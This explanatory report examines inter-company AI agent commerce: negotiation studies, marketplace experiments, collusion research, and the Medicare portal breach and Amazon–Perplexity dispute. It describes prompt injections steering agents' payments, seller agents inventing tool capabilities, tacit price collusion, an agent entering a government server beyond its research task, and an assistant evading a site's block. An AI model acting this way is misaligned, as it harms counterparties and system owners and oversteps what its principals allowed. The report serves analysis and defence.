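Researchers can measure success in an experiment because they see both sides. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with its agent, receive an offer and pay. The larger version had 100 customers, who wanted a meal or a contractor, and 300 businesses, all invented.

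The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with invented awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. The stronger injection was disguised as an emergency alert that rival restaurants were unsafe, much like a false version of the warnings on Moltbook.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt to manipulate it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although the stronger injection affected Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and injections often redirected all their payments to the cheating business. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is now mostly of historical interest. The small models' results still matter, because a consumer or a small shop may run such a model to save money.

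The test that the better models passed was fairly easy because the researchers wrote the manipulative text in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising it until it worked. The agents also communicated through the simulation's own protocol instead of A2A. Still, a dishonest company using A2A could put similar text in its Agent Card, where the sentence promoting Einstein appeared, and in the messages that follow.

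### When nobody is attacking

Suppose the tent maker's agent, with genuine credentials and no intruder controlling it, persuades the retailer's agent to pay $93 for a tent the tent maker would have sold for $86. The price is under the retailer's limit, and both logs are accurate. Access controls raise no alarm, because nobody has accessed anything they shouldn't have.

Companies that trade with each other ordinarily have conflicting interests, which is the main reason that guidance written for agents with a single owner works poorly when agents have different owners. Reid and colleagues likewise attribute the new failures in federated settings to misaligned incentives. A successful prompt injection may well cost more on a single occasion, since it could empty an account. But companies have controls designed to limit that damage, and newer models resist crude attacks better. A conflict of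 interest is present in every sale, and it can be more costly when the other side has a better model.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In an early study, *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over consumer purchases. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, earned 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself. The worst of them, GPT-3.5, earned 14% less. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid only about 2% more.

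Some models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 3% or less for the stronger models. The breaches were most serious when the budget was low, and no model exceeded a budget at or above the list price. The researchers had set one budget below the seller's cost, so that the right choice was to walk away. Many buyers with large budgets revealed them when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and some then paid more than the list price. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, accepting the first price that fell under the limit. A retailer that gives its agent a generous limit may therefore overpay on every order.

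Several of those models are now outdated, and newer work suggests that the best models rarely make the most obvious mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knew more about demand. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagship models.

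The flagships were also good at finding deals that suited both sides, capturing 98.9% of the value that an ideal contract would have created, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. They took about three rounds to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the study's assumptions about how much value is lost to delay, the extra rounds eliminated between a fifth and a third of the possible gains. Liang and Xu treat those assumptions as a stress test, and the real loss may be much smaller for two programs that exchange offers in seconds.

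How the agents divided the gains depended on the company that made the model. When a model negotiated against itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. The tent purchase shows what this could mean in money. The retailer will pay up to $94 and the tent maker will accept $86, so there is $8 to divide. If the buyer's share is s, the price is:

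price = $94 − ($8 × s)

A share of 40% gives a price of $90.80 per tent and a share of 70% gives $88.40, a difference of $240 over 100 tents. When the buyer in the procurement prototype had no competitive rival offer to cite, the average price was $91.88, which corresponds to a share of about 27%. Nobody would investigate a difference of $240 on one order, but a large retailer places thousands of such orders.

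A more capable model doesn't always take the larger share. Qwen's flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gains. The agents' settings mattered more than their capability or maker. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, meaning how much it minded delay, and these patience levels accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the gains were split. A company can choose how patient its agent acts, whatever its real urgency, but it doesn't control the other side's setting and wouldn't know it in a real negotiation.

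### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of model quality with real goods. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. For a week in December 2025, their agents traded on the company's Slack messaging system without human approval. The agents made 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the items.

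The researchers also ran three other versions of the market, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

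The people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A buyer normally sees only one price and has nothing to compare it with.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices once the researchers controlled for what people had asked for their goods. The instruction changed the agent's manner, whereas Liang and Xu gave both sides explicit numbers for the cost of waiting. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with their finding about settings.

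The experiment mostly went well. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent made an ordinary mistake and bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. But the participants were colleagues selling spare belongings to each other, and they all used models from the same developer. Anthropic also notes that it did not make the market especially competitive.

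Agents under more pressure do mislead each other. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two agents haggle over a kilogram of rice. The seller would accept $1.29 but presents $1.95 as a fair price, as a human trader might. More surprisingly, agents that knew more than the other side made softer opening offers and conceded more, so their advantage didn't get them a better price. A retailer whose $94 limit had leaked shouldn't rely on sellers behaving this way, because those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did use a disclosed budget to push up the price.

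### Choosing between sellers

A buyer can protect itself from one hard bargainer by going to another seller, as long as its agent compares them properly. In Magentic Marketplace, agents often failed to. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with a simple rule:

utility = (value × fit) − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If a customer values a meal with live music at $22, a $10 meal with music scores 12 and the same meal without music scores −10.

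When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, some models came close to the highest possible score. Agents scored lower when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered scores further. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred cut the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely choosing the third. A business in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its price. Security reviewers would find nothing to correct, because neither the fast seller nor the buyer's agent has broken a rule.

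These were 2025 models, and the bias may have faded since. A newer experiment, *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), tested how current buyers cope when sellers compete through their descriptions. It used twenty real data tools from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Each was advertised as retrieving facts such as a product's price or an account's follower count. The researchers first ran every tool on every test item to learn which could answer each of the 360 questions per platform.

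They then gave each tool a seller agent. In every round the seller saw its tool's real output, all the competing descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. Its only instruction was to get selected more often, and it could rewrite the tool's description or leave it unchanged. The buyers were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone.

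Tang and colleagues counted two kinds of false claim. If K is the set of fields that a description claims, E the set in the output the seller saw, and D the set the tool really returns for at least half of the test items, then:

unsupported claims = the number of fields in K but not in E

overclaimed fields = the number of fields in K but not in D

The first measures honesty and the second measures accuracy. A seller that advertised a price, a rating and a bestseller rank would have made one unsupported claim if its tool had returned only the price and the rating.

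Sellers on all five models tested came to claim more than the original descriptions had, including things their tools mostly couldn't do. With four of the models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), the exaggeration stayed mild, and descriptions ended with at most 0.8 unsupported claims on average. Buyers were not much worse off, and in 11 of these 16 markets they answered more questions than before, because longer lists of features helped them identify the good tools.

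Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further. Their Amazon descriptions ended up with an average of 4.7 unsupported claims, and they copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions looked alike. The buyers then mostly picked whichever tool was listed first. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%. Tools that could answer almost nothing went from winning no business to winning a quarter or more of it.

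The honest sellers lost as well. With the original descriptions, the best Amazon tool received about 63% of the choices. Its share fell to 11% in the Gemini markets and 47% in the Grok markets, even though Grok's exaggeration was mild.

When Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling the Gemini sales agents to claim only what their tools return, the exaggeration became mild. But the seller writes its agent's instructions, and it profits from leaving that sentence out. Tang and colleagues also cite a simulated market in which merchants' agents invented product features even after being told to be honest.

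### Prices that rise without an agreement

Two sellers' agents can also harm customers without exchanging a message. IMDA's guidance gives this as an example of a multi-agent risk. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues, first released in 2024, in which competing agents repeatedly set prices. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they reached prices and profits above the competitive level.

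The agents' written plans help explain how. Each agent sees what its rival charged last time, so if one cuts its price, the other may cut its own, and both lose profit. An agent that expects this leaves its price where it is. Fish and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning, and the agents then set significantly higher prices. Small changes in the wording of the original instructions also affected prices considerably.

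In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents kept prices high when they were alike and both gave weight to future profits. Prices fell when the two agents differed. The main experiments used open models, and the same pattern appeared with a recent closed-source model.

The researchers also tried telling the agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. Prices fell to between about $1.03 and $1.05, which was close to the cost of making the product and below the price that ordinary competition would have produced. A company that used this instruction might lose most of its margin, so a company worried about competition law would need a more precise instruction.

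Rival suppliers that repeatedly bid against each other on a procurement platform are in a similar position to these pricing agents. If most of them used the same model with similar instructions, the buyer could pay more even though every bid was genuine and every bidder was authorised. The buyer would also struggle to prove wrongdoing, because there would be no secret agreement to find.

### How close are these markets to real ones?

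Every one of these experiments leaves out something that companies rely on when they trade.

| Study | What was at stake | What a real dealing might add |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated consumer purchases | A budget check outside the model |
| Bansal and colleagues | Invented restaurants and contractors | Reviews, refunds and repeat custom |
| Anthropic | Real belongings, with a $100 budget each | Strangers and professional sellers |
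| Liang and Xu | A supply contract defined by formulas | Approval rules and checks on costs, which the researchers deliberately removed |
| Tang and colleagues | Real tools, but no real customers | Prices, brand names and a memory of which tools had failed |
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Simulated prices and profits | New competitors and customers who haggle |

Many of these omissions make agents look worse than they might be in practice. The buyers in the tool market started every question in a new session, so a tool that had failed a hundred times could fool them again. A retailer would remember a tent maker that sold it leaky tents as waterproof, and could demand a refund. False advertising is also illegal in many places, whereas the sellers in the experiment faced no penalty.

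Other omissions have the opposite effect. None of these sellers had a team improving its sales agent month after month, with revenue depending on the results. Tang and colleagues found that just telling the Gemini sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected made them exaggerate more. Reputation also helps less in a first purchase from a stranger, and on Moltbook one person could easily create many agents that appeared independent.

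Evidence from outside the laboratory doesn't yet fill the gap. Moltbook's agents had real owners with real passwords at risk, but the site was used more for talk and cryptocurrency promotion than for ordinary trade. Keelvar's suppliers bid for real contracts, but their agents may be conventional programs that other agents can't persuade.

The age of the models also affects some findings more than others. Exceeding a budget or obeying an obvious prompt injection is an error that developers have good reason to remove, and the stronger models in the newer studies make few such errors. But a sales agent is meant to get a better price for its principal, so there is no reason to expect newer models to stop doing that. The exaggerated tool descriptions came from models released in 2026.

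## Who can investigate, undo and answer for a failure that spans organisations?

When a deal between agents goes wrong, somebody has to work out what happened, limit the damage and decide who pays. If the agents belong to several companies, no single owner can do all of this, and the companies may have to go to court over who pays.

### A disputed order in four logs

At 10:02 a retailer's agent orders 200 tents at $90 each through an online marketplace and specifies flame-retardant fabric. The marketplace's order form has no field for fabric treatment, so its software puts the requirement in a free-text note. A tent maker's agent accepts the order at 10:03. At 10:20 it orders 80 of the tents from a sewing workshop's agent, asking for "the usual family-tent fabric". The workshop's usual fabric is untreated, and the retailer finds out when the tents arrive.

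If every company signed its messages and returned a signed receipt for each message it received, a company's useful records would be the ones another company had signed. Its signed copy of its own message is weak evidence because it could have backdated the message.

| Company | What it holds | What that proves | What that does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The marketplace's receipt for the order | The marketplace received the request for flame-retardant fabric | The request reached the tent maker |
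| Marketplace | The tent maker's acceptance of the order and note | The tent maker's system received the note and accepted the order | The tent maker's model ever read the note |
| Tent maker | The workshop's acceptance of the job | The workshop agreed to make 80 tents in its usual fabric | The workshop knew of any special requirement |
| Workshop | The tent maker's job request | The tent maker asked for the usual fabric | Why it did so, or which customer's order the tents were for |

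The requirement was lost inside the tent maker's system, between 10:03 and 10:20. Only the tent maker could have recorded what its model read and wrote in those 17 minutes. It may not have kept those records, or may not want to share them if they also contain its price rules. Even a full record might show only that the model received the note and produced a job request without the requirement. The tent maker could ask the model why it dropped the requirement, but the answer would be newly generated text, not a record of what happened.

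*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes tracing who passed authority to whom from tracing where each piece of content came from and went. An investigator needs to do both. In the tent dispute, the retailer had authorised its agent to buy and the tent maker had authorised its agent to subcontract, but the investigator loses track of the content. The review argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

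A company might also edit its log before handing it over. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a short code, calculated from the entry and the code before it:

code(n) = H(code(n − 1), entry(n))

H is a hash function, so a change to any old entry changes every later code. If the tent maker's agent put its latest code in each message to the retailer, the retailer could later check the log against those codes without having seen the entries at the time. Each entry should also include a random number, or the retailer might discover a price floor by trying every likely figure. The codes would show that nobody had rewritten the log since the tent maker sent them, but the log could still be incomplete, because software that never records the model's input leaves no gap in the chain.

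### Why neither company can test the whole system

The retailer can test its own agent against a simulated seller, but it would have to guess the tent maker's model, instructions and price rules. The simulation would also leave out the workshop, which the retailer had never heard of.

To be 95% confident that a serious failure occurs less than once in 1,000 negotiations, the retailer would need about 3,000 test runs against the real sales agent without one, because (1 − 0.001)^3,000 is about 0.05. The tent maker has a good reason to refuse these tests, since 3,000 mock negotiations would let the retailer find the $86 floor by trial and error. If the retailer ran them without asking, it might place real orders or appear to be attacking the tent maker's system.

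The results would also soon be out of date. A marketplace with 50 buyers and 50 sellers has 2,500 possible pairs of agents, and when one seller changes its model, 50 of those pairs need testing again. Reid and colleagues recommend controls that depend on multi-agent evaluation, which they list as a gap in current methods. A shared test environment would help, though the companies would have to agree on who runs it and what each must contribute.

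### Why neither company can take it back

By the time the retailer complains, the workshop has cut the fabric and the tent maker has paid for the work. The tent maker can offer a refund or replacements, but each is a new transaction that needs its consent.

A company that reverses a deal on its own may breach a contract. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, left its market short of normal orders. Software then completed several trades with a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held by a majority that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Quoine's terms said completed orders were irreversible.

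Data can be even harder to recover than money. If the retailer's agent sends the tent maker a confidential forecast by mistake, the tent maker can delete the file but cannot prove that no copy is left, because copies may remain in its backups, its agent's memory and the fabric mill's planning system.

A court order doesn't remove this problem. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a March 2026 injunction in which a US judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. An appeal court has since set the injunction aside. If it had stood, Amazon would still have depended largely on Perplexity to find every copy.

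### The Medicare portal

In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident is unusually well documented, and it shows what happens when one organisation's agent causes a failure that another organisation has to deal with. The agent was not negotiating with another agent, so the incident is not evidence about bargaining or mandates.

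Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia.

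| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address that takes security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
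| 15 September | The staff confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI sent its warning 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after its security team recorded the incident. The government then took another nine days to get the warning from a public inbox to the people responsible for a national response. A contact address agreed in advance would have shortened those nine days, but not OpenAI's delay in sending the warning.

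OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia could examine its own server, but OpenAI had the records of the agent's task and of what it tried elsewhere. The agency began investigating only after it found OpenAI's email.

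Australia's main duty to report data breaches probably did not apply. An organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information and serious harm to any of those people is likely (Miralis, Dennis and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The duty also falls on the organisation that holds the information, so it would have fallen on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach, rather than on OpenAI, which did.

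The Australian government has moved quickly by legislative standards. By 25 September it was considering a law enforcement response and mandatory breach reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

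The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Such reporting would cover cases like this one, in which an agent misbehaves but probably exposes nobody's personal information. Some coverage, such as the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), made the reporting duty sound more settled than it is.

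The review also covered criminal law, and the government is weighing a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking offences usually require proof that a person intended the access or was at least reckless, which is hard to show when the agent's owner asked only for research on medical spending. "Failure to prevent" offences usually punish a company for lacking adequate safeguards, so prosecutors would not need to find a guilty individual, but they would still need evidence from inside the company. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* warns that people suing over a privacy breach may be unable to get evidence of what the AI company did to cause it.

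### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

US law recognised contracts made by software before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if nobody at either company knew of the deal or read its terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters expected that advances in AI might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and left it to the courts to interpret the statute accordingly. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

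Most disputes will therefore likely be about attribution. If the retailer's agent accepts an order after finance has cut its spending limit, the retailer will probably have to honour the order, because it chose to use the agent and never told the tent maker about the cut. If a thief places the order with a stolen key, the retailer can argue that the order was not its act, and the strength of its security procedures will count as evidence.

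Prompt injection falls between these cases. The order comes from the retailer's agent, but someone else's text caused it. If that text came from the tent maker, the retailer could claim that the tent maker had deceived it. Neither statute specifically addresses cases where the text came from a third party and the tent maker is innocent.

UETA has two rules on mistakes. Under the first, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's program can usually cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct it. This rule covers errors by individuals, so it might not help the customer in the refund example, whose browser agent accepted store credit instead of cash. The second rule applies when two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one of them follows it, that party can escape the effects of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.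 Companies that agree on such a procedure therefore have a legal reason to follow it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 as a template for national legislation, so it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

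Under an optional provision, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew this or should have known it. Suppose a glitch makes the tent maker's agent offer $90 tents for $9. The tent maker could not reasonably have expected that, and the retailer should realise it. The provision would not help a retailer whose agent paid $93 for a tent it could have bought for $86, because the retailer could reasonably have expected a price under its own limit.

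The provision also leaves unclear what a company "knows" when its software makes a deal with no human watching. The Singapore court faced this question because Quoine also argued that the trades rested on a mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model generates its offers during the negotiation, so its developer's state of mind months earlier is much less informative about the deal.

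A company can also be liable for what its software says even when no contract is in dispute. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, despite the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. Courts may be less sympathetic to companies that negotiate as equals, especially if their contract bars them from relying on unsigned statements.

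### Whether a site may refuse a customer's agent

In the United States, a website can block an agent that its customer has authorised, but it may not be able to use anti-hacking law against the agent's developer. The leading case concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon says it told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that evaded the barrier.

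Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It won an injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the injunction and then set it aside on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a user gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person". It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

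The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" on the facts before the judges, who left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case continues in the lower court.

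Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeal court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling depended on the facts before the court, so a different account of what those servers do could matter.

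Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there received a notice saying that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

This approach moves the legal risk from the developer towards the customer. The online shop in the refund example could require customers to declare their agents, and a customer who didn't would breach its terms. But the shop would first have to detect the agent, and few shops want to sue their customers over a $50 refund. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could face legal claims for everyday browsing if more sites set such terms. He also sees why the law might support a site that has clearly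 said no.

Even if Australian courts followed the court's reasoning, it would do little to help OpenAI in a case like the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was running its own agent. Perplexity could point to a customer who had chosen to use its tool.

### How trading partners settled these matters before

Companies' computers have ordered goods from each other for decades through electronic data interchange (EDI), which uses fixed formats for documents such as purchase orders and invoices. Many companies sign a trading-partner agreement before they exchange these documents. The American Bar Association published a model agreement in 1990, and the European Commission recommended one in 1994. Both settle in advance several questions that come up in the tent dispute.

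| Question | What a model agreement provides | What it leaves open for language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the order arrive? | It has no effect until the recipient's computer can access it, and an acknowledgement is conclusive proof of receipt (US) | The model may still ignore part of the order |
| What if a message is garbled? | The recipient must say so, or the sender's record of the contents prevails (US) | A message can be perfectly readable and still ambiguous |
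| Who answers for a company that carries the messages? | The party that uses it (US) | An agent may choose an intermediary by itself |
| What must each side record? | A complete, unaltered record of all messages, in order, for at least three years (EU) | Investigators may also need the model's version, instructions and inputs |
| How do the parties test the connection? | A technical annex sets out tests and trials (EU) | A successful test may not predict how a new model will behave |

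These agreements would have prevented an argument over whether the tent maker received the note, but they would not have explained why its agent left the requirement out. An EDI program copies a value from one field to another, so companies that agree on the fields have also agreed on most of what can happen. Language-model agents are useful partly because they can handle requests that fit no field, such as one for flame-retardant fabric.

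The agreements also depend on the parties knowing each other. Somebody at each company has to negotiate, sign and update them, which is worthwhile for a supplier that delivers every month but not for one that an agent has just found.

### Can contract and liability replace technical control?

Companies that already know each other can often settle a failure through their existing contracts. In the tent dispute, the retailer doesn't have to learn why the requirement disappeared, because its contract is with the tent maker, which accepted an order for flame-retardant tents and delivered 80 without the treatment. If the workshop had been at fault, the tent maker could have claimed against it in turn. Each claim needs the records of the two companies in that contract, and the marketplace's log if the order went through it, so nobody has to reconstruct the whole chain. Liability also gives each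 company a reason to supervise its own agent, which it can do better than any outsider. Companies have traded on this basis for centuries without access to each other's internal records.

The main weakness of court action is that it is slow. By Amazon's account, Perplexity got round the barrier in less than a day. Amazon obtained an injunction 202 days after putting the barrier up, and the appeal court set the injunction aside less than five months later. A faulty agent could make thousands of purchases in that time. Some contractual remedies are much faster, such as withholding payment, suspending a seller from a platform or disputing a charge under a card network's rules. But each works only if a payment has not yet been made or an intermediary has power over the other side.

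Proof is also expensive compared with the size of many losses. A claim is worth bringing only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of winning, L the amount at stake and c the cost of the claim. If a seller's agent invents a feature and the buyer overpays by $800, a buyer with an even chance of winning should not spend more than $400 on the claim. One letter from a lawyer could use that up.

Small losses therefore tend to go unpunished, and sellers can work that out. If a seller gains $800 from each false description and has to pay for only one in ten, it profits unless that one costs it at least $8,000. Contract damages normally cover only the buyer's actual loss. A regulator or a platform can add up many small losses and impose a larger penalty, but it needs records from many buyers to find the pattern.

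Money is also a poor remedy for some failures. Damages can pay for 80 replacement tents, but they cannot undo the disclosure of a sales forecast to a competitor or a patient's medical history to a stranger. A company has to rely on preventing such leaks.

Liability is least useful against strangers, because a court needs a defendant who can be identified, is within its reach and has enough assets to pay. On a site like Moltbook, which hardly checked who its users were, a claimant might never find one. A seller in an open market could collect payments under one name, disappear and return under another. OpenAI, by contrast, is a well-known company that searched its own records and reported its own agent. If the agent in the Medicare portal had belonged to someone who kept quiet, Services Australia might never have known there was anyone to pursue.

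## What can a company do alone, and what needs shared rules?

Contracts and courts mostly deal with failures after they happen. To prevent one, a company has to know which controls it can apply itself, which need a trading partner's agreement, and which depend on public services that may not exist yet. Reid and colleagues sorted controls roughly this way in their August 2026 study for Australia's industry department.

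For each type of failure, they list conditions that make it more likely and controls that might prevent it, limit the harm or test whether other controls work. They also name who can apply each control. They drew on published research and their small industry consultation, and used AI tools to help search and summarise the literature.

They ran no experiments and give no figure for how much harm most of the controls prevent. They list only a selection of controls and don't prescribe any, because a control that makes sense for a large contract may cost too much for a small one. They also leave out dealings between two consumers' agents, and failures caused by a person breaking the agreed rules. The second omission matters in commerce because a supplier that signs an agreement may still have a reason to cheat.

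### What each company can do alone

Reid and colleagues describe two opposite ways to design an agent for the open setting. A company can give the agent a narrow task and few powers, or it can build a general-purpose agent that relies on shared identity and reputation services to decide whom to trust. Those services are still immature, so a company acting alone mostly has to choose the narrow design.

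The retailer could let its procurement agent choose between two models of tent and accept any price up to $94, but give it no way to sign up for a subscription or change payment details. The tent maker could withhold its $86 price floor from its sales agent, which would instead send each proposed price to an ordinary program that returns only yes or no. The agent then couldn't disclose the figure, although a patient buyer could still estimate it from a series of refusals.

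A narrow agent also misses good deals that don't fit its rules. Suppose delivery normally costs $3 a tent, and the tent maker offers tents at $95 each with free delivery. This is cheaper than paying $94 plus delivery, but the retailer's agent would have to decline it or ask a person.

The second control is to keep each counterparty's information separate. Developers mostly train language models to serve one user at a time, so an agent negotiating with four suppliers may reveal one supplier's offer while explaining its position to another. The retailer can run four separate sessions and use ordinary software to control what passes between them. The software might pass on a rival's price of $89 but withhold the rival's name and stock levels. Separating the sessions completely would weaken the retailer's position, because the agent couldn't use one supplier's offer to bargain with another.

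Treating messages as data takes more work than telling the model to ignore instructions from strangers. Reid and colleagues suggest using a quarantined agent, which has no power to act, to read and paraphrase untrusted text. The retailer could have this agent reduce each supplier's message to a price, a quantity and a delivery date, and pass only those to the procurement agent. A prompt injection might then produce a wrong price, but it could not directly trigger a payment. The procurement agent would also miss any useful information that doesn't fit those three fields, such as a warning that one batch of tents has a weak zip.

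Web addresses in a message need the same caution. Zenity Labs has demonstrated a prompt injection that made an OpenClaw agent open a chat channel on Telegram and accept messages from an attacker's bot there. A company can prevent this by letting its agent connect only to services on an approved list. The retailer's agent then couldn't follow a link to a new supplier's catalogue until somebody had approved the site.

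Spending caps limit the damage if the other controls fail. The retailer could allow $2,000 for a first order from an unknown seller and $5,000 for all open orders with unknown sellers. It needs the second limit too, because one fraudster may run ten sellers. Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on how often an agent acts or uses a tool, and a written policy on when it should stop dealing with someone. They acknowledge that these thresholds are hard to set.

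The retailer should be slow to raise a cap just because the other agent has cooperated. A seller can deliver several small orders and then disappear with the payment for a large one. Models also seem poor at spotting deception. In an experiment cited by Reid and colleagues, based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiver's role won 70% of games, whereas skilled human players win about equally often on either side. However, a low cap makes an honest new supplier wait for larger orders.

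Human approval makes most sense for acts that are hard to reverse, such as accepting a price or sharing a forecast. Reviewing 1,000 orders at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. If the retailer reviews only large orders, the threshold should apply to the running total with each supplier. Otherwise its agent could place ten small orders that add up to a large one, and nobody would review them.

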